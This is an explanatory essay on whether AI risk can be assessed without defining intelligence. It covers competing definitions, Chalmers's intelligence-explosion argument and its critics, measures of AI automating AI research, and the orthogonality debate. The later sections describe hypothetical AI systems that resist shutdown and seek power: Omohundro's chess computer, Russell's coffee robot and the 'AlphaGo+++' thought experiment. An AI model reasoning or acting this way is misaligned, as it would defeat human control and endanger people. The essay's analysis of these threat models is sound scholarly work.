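# Can AI risk be assessed without defining intelligence, and what does that mean for public concern?

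## What the question asks, and what "intelligence" has been taken to mean

AI risk assessment means working out what harm artificial intelligence could do and how likely that harm is. The harms discussed range from fraud and computer break-ins to a loss of human control over powerful machines. The researchers who study them have no agreed definition of intelligence, and neither do psychologists. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) cites a 1986 report that two dozen prominent psychologists had all defined the word somewhat differently. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still compares competing definitions.

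People who warn about AI often reply that the definition of intelligence doesn't matter, because a machine that can shut down a power grid can do so whatever anyone calls it. Critics answer that nobody can assess an undefined quantity, and that the claim that danger rises with intelligence can't be proved wrong unless someone explains what intelligence is.

*Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, supports both positions. It first compares intelligence to quantities in physics, where a report that something "moved 5" is useless without a unit, and nobody can enforce a speed limit without knowing how fast things move. Later it argues that a system able to plan, manipulate or deceive poses the same risk whether it does so through true intelligence or sophisticated pattern matching. The two passages are consistent because the chapter switches from measuring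 intelligence to measuring capabilities, meaning particular things that testers can watch a system do. So the critic seems right that something needs a definition, but may be wrong that it has to be intelligence.

### Three ways to set a definition aside

Advice to set the definition aside can mean any of three things, and people slide between them.

Assessing AI risk without defining intelligence sometimes means dropping the word. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher quoted by CeSIA, advises people to discuss AI risk in terms of capabilities. She says listeners define intelligence differently, associate it with consciousness, or dismiss the risks because nobody has defined it. The philosopher David Chalmers did something similar for the argument that machines would design ever better machines. But dropping the word doesn't always remove the idea. A warning about "systems that outperform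 people at planning, persuasion, science and everything else that matters" is still about intelligence on several of the definitions below.

Defining intelligence sometimes means simply stipulating a measure. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) did this for the question of whether machines can think. He wrote that settling the meaning of "think" by common usage would leave the answer to something like a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question with one about how a machine would do in a parlour game. Someone who stipulates a measure doesn't need to explain what intelligence is, but they do need to give a reason to believe that a high score is related to danger, and the measure alone can't provide one.

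Assessing AI risk without defining intelligence sometimes means not asking whether a machine really is intelligent, in the sense of understanding anything or being conscious. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines machine intelligence but leaves this question aside. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes no measurable difference to performance, it is of no practical concern, and if it does make a difference, a measure of performance already reflects it. Turing similarly granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve it first.

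An objection to one of these moves may not apply to the others. The complaint that "intelligence" has no agreed meaning is a good objection to a forecast that uses the word, but not to a warning that lists what a machine can do. A critic who insists that computers don't truly understand has to explain what a machine with understanding would do differently before the point bears on risk.

### A test for when the definition matters

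Whether people need to define intelligence depends on the claim they want to make. By one workable test, they can leave it undefined if they would reach the same verdict on the claim under every serious candidate definition.

Whether a disputed word needs defining depends on the question, as viruses show. Biologists disagree about whether a virus is alive, but nobody has to settle that to know that smallpox kills people. The number of living things in a bucket of seawater, however, changes enormously depending on whether viruses are included.

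A candidate definition is serious if researchers have put it forward to explain, compare or build intelligent systems. Without this restriction, anyone could break the test by defining intelligence as, say, whatever is harmless. A claim that fails the test can still be true and describe a real risk, but the speaker has to name the definition they are using.

### The candidates

Turing thought the question "can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent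 chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. He acknowledged "a very strong" objection, that a machine might do something that counted as thinking and yet lose because it was so unlike a person, but replied that this need not trouble anyone if some machine could win. So a machine that loses may still be able to think, though winning is evidence that it can. Turing considered the old question empty but still saw something to fear. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he imagined machines that think more intelligently than people do and called this a new danger which "can give us anxiety".

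In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The definition doesn't specify what makes an activity intellectual. Good took that as understood and required the machine to far surpass people at every such activity.

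The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a closely related definition of superintelligence in 2014. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition allows for some domains where the machine does worse than humans, and it doesn't specify whose interest counts.

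Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that would fit a fly, a person or a learning program. They boiled down dozens of expert definitions to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent takes actions, an environment sends back observations and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins, worth a dollar, after a right guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. With biased coins an intelligent player would notice and switch. The formula is

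$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, a rule that determines the next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in a given environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long irregular string needs a long program. Each environment's score V is multiplied by a weight, 2 to the power of minus K(μ), which halves with each extra bit of complexity. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of these weighted scores over all environments in E.

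Simple environments therefore count for far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that, on average, follow Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Because the measure is so general, no procedure can compute K exactly, so nobody can compute Υ. The formula defines intelligence without giving a way to test for it, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) identifies as the measure's major drawback.

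Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, also ties intelligence to goals, but without summing over every possible world. In the 2019 version that Häggström quotes, the better a thing's chances of getting "what it wants" by acting on its perceptions, the more intelligent it is. Russell stressed in his interview with Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that the standard definition covers both humans and machines. Because computers have limited time and memory, he proposes a more practical target in *Defining Intelligence*, the "bounded optimal" program, which does better in a particular class of environments than any other program that could run on the same machine. Following the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, Häggström classifies Russell's definition and Legg and Hutter's as instrumental intelligence, which is skill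 at reaching whatever goal one has. He classifies Bostrom's as general intelligence, a broad set of abilities at or above the human level.

Chollet thinks performance at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can reach almost any level at a chosen task, and its score will not show whether it could cope with a different one. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it got) and how far the new situations depart from what it practised on. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

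Chollet denies that his definition is the "one true" definition of intelligence and asks only that it be useful for research. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole broad, everyday concept reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work). It warns that tests built on Chollet's idea may end up measuring skill at one class of abstract puzzle.

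### One program under six definitions

A hypothetical program can find flaws in software better than any person or team. Given the code of a hospital's network or a bank's payment system, it returns the errors an intruder could use to get in. It can do nothing else, not even hold a conversation or play noughts and crosses, and it no longer learns, because its developers froze it when they released it.

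| Candidate | Is the flaw-finder intelligent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | No verdict | It loses the imitation game at once, but losing proves nothing |
| Good | Not ultraintelligent | It surpasses people in one intellectual activity out of many |
| Bostrom | Not superintelligent | It exceeds people in a single domain |
| Legg and Hutter | Barely | It fails in nearly every environment, including the simplest |
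| Russell | Very, at its own job | Its actions achieve its objective in the environments it was built for |
| Chollet | No | It is a finished skill and acquires no new ones |

Legg and Hutter's verdict follows from their treatment of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Deep Blue played superb chess but has "very low" universal intelligence by their formula, because chess is one fairly complex environment and the machine was useless in all the others. Suppose that the shortest description of the flaw-finding task takes 1,000 bits, surely an underestimate. Perfect performance then adds at most 2 to the power of minus 1,000 to the program's score, a decimal with some 300 zeros before the first other digit. A toy environment with a ten-bit description can add up to about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and mostly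 repeats the best one, and by the same reasoning the flaw-finder also ranks below that learner. Since the flaw-finder is dangerous and the learner is harmless, the order by intelligence is the reverse of the order by danger for this pair of programs.

On Russell's account, how intelligent a program is depends on the class of environments it is judged in. The flaw-finder may come close to the best program its hardware could run if that class is software in need of inspection, but it is hopeless if the class is ordinary life. One could also object that a frozen program doesn't want anything, in which case "what it wants" has to mean the objective its developers gave it.

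Chollet's answer rests on a distinction between an intelligent system and a skill program. In his terms, the training procedure that produces a game-playing network is an intelligent system, and the finished network is a skill program, the fixed result of that training. The flaw-finder is also a skill program. When a person plays excellent chess, observers can infer intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range.

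Researchers who care about efficiency can still disagree with him about the frozen program. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines acquisition efficiency as the useful structure a system gains while learning, divided by the energy it dissipates as work during that learning. A deployed system that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its acquisition efficiency is zero. The paper explicitly says that such a system's intelligence is not zero, because the paper counts the structure already accumulated separately. By that measure, the flaw-finder has plenty of intelligence.

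So the candidate definitions give different answers about whether the program is intelligent and how it ranks against other programs. But whichever definition is used, someone with a list of the ways into the hospital's network can get in, so the claim "this program could help an intruder do serious damage" passes the test.

### Harm and likelihood

A risk is a possible harm taken together with its likelihood, and a definition can matter to one and not the other.

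The harm from the flaw-finder depends on which systems run the faulty code and what happens when they fail. Once the program exists, the likelihood of harm depends on who holds it and how quickly owners repair their software, which they can do using the same list of flaws. Intelligence matters only earlier, when someone estimates how likely it is that anyone will build such a program. A forecaster who watches for gains in Chollet's kind of intelligence might see none and feel safe while developers use enough data to produce the skill, which a forecaster tracking task performance would have anticipated.

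Task scores can also mislead, because they provide little information about tasks that nobody has tried. If a system learns new skills quickly from little practice, people can use it in ways that no tester thought to check. Chollet's measure provides information that a list of past successes lacks about how likely those uses are. This issue doesn't arise in the flaw-finder example because the example rules out any other use.

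Definitions of intelligence can also alter a risk by influencing what engineers build. *AI where are we now and where can we go from here* reports a lecture in which Russell suggested that some of AI's problems may come from a misunderstanding about intelligence. On his account, researchers equated intelligence with achieving objectives, then built machines to pursue the objectives people wrote into them. If he is right, the definition contributes to the danger, even where people can recognize the danger without it.

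The flaw-finder example favors skipping definitions because its description already includes the dangerous skill. The most disputed warnings concern a machine that would outthink people at nearly everything and perhaps escape their control as a result. Superintelligence is part of the claim in those warnings, so the test has to be applied to each premise of the argument.

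## Stating the argument without the word intelligence

Good's reasoning, that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines, is still the best-known argument that superintelligence will arrive. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split it into premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they reject. He uses three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, means one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

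1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. Every step is conditional on "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

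For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that engineers may one day simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. For the second, he points out that people can usually improve a method of making software soon after it first works. The third premise is Good's and depends on the claim, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

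Chalmers admits that the argument so far assumes that intelligence exists and that observers can compare it between systems. Without that assumption, "AI+" and "AI++" don't mean anything. Under the candidate definitions, the flaw-finding program ranged from barely intelligent to very intelligent, which shows how much depends on this assumption. So Chalmers wrote a second version of the argument, under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence".

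### G and H

The second version replaces intelligence with specific cognitive capacities, such as programming ability, that observers can compare between systems. Chalmers refers to two of these capacities by letters instead of naming them.

G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better (or more than proportionately better) at creating systems with G. He calls this ability to create systems with G G′, and measures it by the highest level of G that a system could give to something it builds. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake. His examples include the capacity to do science, create weapons and take over the world.

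These quantities are related in two ways. G strictly tracks H if a system with more G always has at least proportionately more H, so that 10 per cent more G brings at least 10 per cent more H. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, a high enough G guarantees at least that level. Under loose tracking, a hundredfold rise in H might require a thousandfold rise in G.

The argument now has only two premises. The first is that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that G strictly tracks G′ throughout the line of systems that follows. The second is that G loosely tracks H in the same line. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far above human levels.

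To see why, call people AI₀ and call the first system they build with more G than their own AI₁. Let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s G to theirs, which is greater than 1. Since AI₁ has δ times as much G as people do, strict tracking means that it is at least δ times as good at creating systems with G. People were able to create AI₁, so AI₁ can create a system with at least δ times the G of AI₁. The same reasoning applies to that system and to each one after it:

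$$G(\mathrm{AI}_{n+1}) \ge \delta \, G(\mathrm{AI}_n), \qquad \text{so} \qquad G(\mathrm{AI}_n) \ge \delta^{\,n}\, G(\mathrm{AI}_0)$$

Suppose people score 100 on some scale of G and can build a machine that scores 110. Then δ is 1.1, the next machine scores at least 121, and the one after that at least 133. At that rate, G takes 49 generations to grow a hundredfold. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, H takes 73 generations to grow that much. Chalmers points out that the argument only needs G to keep amplifying itself for as many generations as it takes to reach the level in question.

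The result is very different if the gains shrink. If the first generation gains 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, G levels off at about 1.21 times its starting value. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this possibility as an objection to the original argument. Chalmers replied in a second paper, *The Singularity*, that his argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step, so a shrinking series isn't a counterexample to the logic. McDermott would have to show that real systems follow such a series. Chalmers agrees that the argument may depend on whether they do, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on the proportionality thesis.

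### The choice of scale

Some questions about measurement remain even without the word "intelligence". By Chalmers's basic definition, a number measures a capacity if it ranks systems in the right order. But the logarithm of that number ranks them in the same order, so it also measures the same capacity.

On the first scale, the machines that improve by 10 per cent a generation go from 100 to more than 10,000 in 49 generations. If we record the base-10 logarithm of each score instead, the same machines go from 2 to just over 4, so a hundredfold increase becomes a doubling. The first premise is also false on the logarithmic scale, because each generation adds the same 0.04 points, which is a shrinking share of the total. A suitably stretched scale would have the opposite effect, and the series that levels off at 1.21 would appear to grow towards infinity.

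Chalmers noticed this problem in the original argument. He wrote that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, so he restricted it to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence well enough. That restriction is awkward for the second version, which was supposed to do without those intuitions. A better answer is to choose a capacity that already has natural units, such as the hours a programming job takes or the computing needed to train a system. Researchers can do this without defining intelligence, but they still have to say what they are counting and why it matters.

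### Whether any capacity amplifies itself

The second version can be valid even though G is only a placeholder. But it gives no reason to expect an explosion unless someone names a capacity and shows that it meets the first premise. Chalmers suggests programming ability, since people can plausibly create better programmers than themselves, and those programmers can plausibly create better ones still.

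The argument doesn't work for every capacity that sounds self-amplifying. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by imagining a "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers, including at teaching teachers, and so sets off a "teaching explosion". No one expects this to happen. Chalmers says it's far from clear that anyone can train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The limits of the human brain might also reduce the gains. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, any reason to treat machine design differently has to come from facts about machine design.

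Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for those facts. He is replying to Bostrom, not Chalmers, but he makes a similar move. Bostrom's superintelligence outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest, and Benthall points out that the only domains that matter for an explosion are those a system would use to improve itself. He asks how hard improvement is in those domains, using Bostrom's own model. In that model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in line with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. But if recalcitrance also rises in line with intelligence, the two increases cancel out and the system gains about the same amount each year. Benthall thinks a system might well use up the easy improvements first and then have to search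 longer for each new one.

Benthall applies this to prediction, which he considers part of any improvement in intelligence. An ideal predictor starts with some beliefs and updates them correctly as data comes in. Its updates are already correct, so it can't make them more accurate, and it can't run faster than its hardware allows. It has no intelligent way to change its starting beliefs, and it can get better data only by interacting with the world. Benthall therefore concludes that a system can't improve much just by rewriting itself.

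These limits exist, but they rule out an explosion only if systems are already close to them. Training methods, at least, weren't close in 2019. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. AI companies also keep buying new chips and collecting new data, so the isolated machine in Benthall's analysis isn't much like the systems in their laboratories. Benthall doesn't claim that his argument is decisive.

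The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough to produce a singularity. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies increased research spending enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in its productivity. Thorstad adds that resources and the laws of physics limit growth, and that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous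 and the last tenth doesn't change, it runs only ten times faster overall.

He also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power, citing a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. Whether gains look linear also depends on the scale. Players' strength in chess and Go is usually given as an Elo rating, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A steady rise in Elo points therefore multiplies the odds of winning at a steady rate, and the same progress would look exponential if it were reported as odds. This reply doesn't obviously work for weather forecasts or protein folding.

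Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin by comparison. He observes that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet it seems to have allowed Turing to design a computer when an average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also says that the example switches between intelligence and design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The second version of Chalmers's argument avoids the switch by using design capacity throughout, but the example then fits badly, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

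I.e., the historical record favours Thorstad on long runs of growth.

He is much less sceptical about short ones, and accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. This matters for risk because a system might become dangerous long before it is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Chalmers adds that speed could make up for some of the missing growth. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years, and says it would be many levels beyond us even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours.

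### Whether the capacities people care about would follow

Even if programming ability did amplify itself, people would have little reason to fear the explosion if it affected nothing except programming. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, meaning that a self-amplifying capacity, G, might increase greatly without much change in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Many mental abilities are correlated in humans, and psychologists summarise the pattern as a general factor called g. But this pattern may not hold in machines, as the flaw-finder illustrates.

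Chalmers has two replies. First, an explosion requires the correlation between G and H to hold in only one type of system. Second, G can lead to H indirectly, if systems with more G are better at creating other systems that have H. In his example, a brilliant machine designer might be good at designing happy machines without being happy itself. Similarly, a system that only knew how to build AI might build another that was very good at biology.

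The second reply only partly answers the objection. To build a system that is good at biology, a designer needs a way to tell good biology from bad, which may require laboratory results that programming skill can't supply. The designer also has to choose to build it, and Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, including deliberate prevention, is the most likely obstacle to an explosion. He himself calls the extent of the correlations a "substantive open question" and says only that he suspects there will be enough of them.

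### AI research as a candidate for G

AI research is now the most natural candidate for G, since it produces AI systems and those systems can do some of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an R&D Automation Index to track how much of the company's research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic rated more than 90 per cent of the work at AL3 or above and 26 per cent at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent at AL4 in February. It rated none at AL5.

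Anthropic compiled these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If the ratings are roughly right, people at one company handed over much more of their work to Claude in six months. This is evidence about who does the research, but the first premise is about how much better each generation is at producing the next.

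These can be far apart. If the 26 per cent is a share of working hours, and Claude does all of that work instantly while everything else takes as long as before, the research takes 74 per cent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, which is the kind of constraint Thorstad predicted.

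Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, got access to some of that evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of it was also open to several interpretations, and METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain.

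Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors offer a way to turn such evidence into an answer. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no additional researchers or chips. Their condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system of a given ability. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is the AI's capability. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in the subscript changes when the second rises by 1 per cent. The first term covers the effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones, including Thorstad's problem that easy discoveries are made first. The second covers the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms.

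Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.5. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent, the loop adds 0.4. The total is 0.9, and percentage growth slows. If the 0.8 rises to 1.2, the loop adds 0.6, the total is 1.1, and percentage growth accelerates. A total of 1 gives steady percentage growth, as with Chalmers's machines that improve by 10 per cent each generation, provided that every generation takes equally long.

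In this version, the choice of capability score also doesn't affect whether there is an acceleration. Efficiency can be measured by how much computing developers save. Capability has no such natural unit, but it appears once as an effect and once as a cause, so any change of scale cancels out when the two elasticities are multiplied.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly four times needed. They conclude that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough, but seem to be getting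 stronger and could cross the threshold in the near future. They stress the "vast uncertainty" in the data and the model. A total below 1 doesn't mean that progress is slow or about to level off, since companies keep adding chips and researchers.

A rising trend doesn't show that the rise will continue, either. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. Thorstad gives a good example of why that isn't enough. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would instead flatten at around 11 billion by 2100.

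Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress might be limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI systems against research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and they allow that the narrow ones could improve rapidly while the broad ones lag. This is Chalmers's correlation obstacle in a form that companies could measure. A rapid rise in the ability to improve AI would raise the risk of a particular harm only if the abilities needed to cause that harm also rose, and those abilities have to be named and tested individually.

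## Whether the argument for catastrophe relies on two meanings of intelligence

Even if all of Chalmers's premises are true, they show only that superintelligence will arrive, and it might be benevolent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must also assume that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have argued the opposite, that more rational beings better understand what is moral and are better able to do it.

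In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) defended a stronger version of this assumption, which he called the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. A brilliant mind could, for example, care only about counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, combine the thesis with the prediction that superintelligence will arrive:

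1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction).

They accept each premise under the meaning of "intelligence" that makes it true, but object that the two meanings differ, so nothing follows from combining the premises. They say this objection goes beyond complaining that nobody has defined intelligence. Logicians call the error equivocation. For example, someone could argue that a feather is light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise is true in one sense of "light", but the first is about weight and the second is about color, so the argument doesn't rule out a crow's black feathers.

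Müller and Cannon say that premise 1 is about general intelligence, because it relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, because Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis using "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which can serve any goal. One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of a general mind, and the rest of that mind might change its goals.

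### Two attempts at a repair

The obvious fix is to use one meaning of intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon doubt premise 2 when it is read as being about general intelligence, because a general intelligence should be able to think about its goals. They say a person brought up to care only about paperclips could reflect on that goal and give it up, and they expect an intellect far beyond ours to be able to do the same.

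If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, they doubt premise 1. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but endangers nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

People who worry about such machines usually answer with the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom stated in the same paper. He argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help achieve almost any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a computer whose only goal is to maximise its chess performance. After a lot of self-improvement, it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help, and it may conclude that killing everybody is the safest way to get them. Russell makes the same point with a robot told to fetch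 coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

Müller and Cannon reply that Omohundro's computer, unlike AlphaGo, can think about things beyond the game. They regard this ability to move between narrow and wide "frames" as an important feature of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can realise that its power supply matters to its chess wouldn't also realise that it ought to reflect on its goals.

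The general is an awkward example for them, though. She changes her plans at every level, but always to win the war. She shows that an agent can move between many frames while keeping one goal, as Omohundro's computer does.

### The Go machine

Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved Go program, to show how arbitrary the stopping point looks. On the standard story, they say, four thoughts are accessible to it: that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it won't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too. Ten other thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible, including that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that killing all humans has negative utility, and that some things matter more than winning at Go.

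Häggström replies that "accessible" has two meanings as well. A claim is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything people can, so all fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible. Strong accessibility also depends on whether the claim is true, since more intelligence makes it harder to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström says that to an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" just means fewer wins, so killing everyone without changing the number of wins has a utility of exactly zero.

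This overlooks that the machine could also understand the words as people use them, a possibility Häggström allows for. If "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or more suffering on balance, the machine can work out that killing everyone has negative utility. But he expects it to go on with its plan anyway, because its goal concerns Go and not the Commandments.

Readers raised the same point when the two philosophers asked for criticism in a thread on the online forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One of the philosophers wrote that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis says a machine cannot even consider certain moral claims. A commenter answered that agents can consider any claim without being motivated by it. Bostrom's wording supports the commenter, since it mentions intelligence and final goals but not beliefs. Dung (2024),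 in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also argues that the objection from moral reasoning misunderstands the claim that intelligence and goals are independent.

The list of fourteen thoughts therefore doesn't refute orthogonality, though a machine that can think all of them might still change its mind about pursuing Go.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon see four ways a general superintelligence might keep acting on a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but not do it, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They find all four hard to believe, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

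Häggström argues that a machine unable to reflect wouldn't be a superintelligence, because it would lack an ability that people have. That depends on Bostrom's definition. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises whatever reward its designers specify and can't revise it. It would need too much computation to be built, but it does extremely well on Legg and Hutter's measure. One LessWrong commenter cited a version of it as a superintelligence whose goals don't change, and another objected that it can't reason about goals at all. Both can be right, because by Legg and Hutter's definition a machine can be superintelligent and still be unable to change its goal. That makes the case for danger easier to make.

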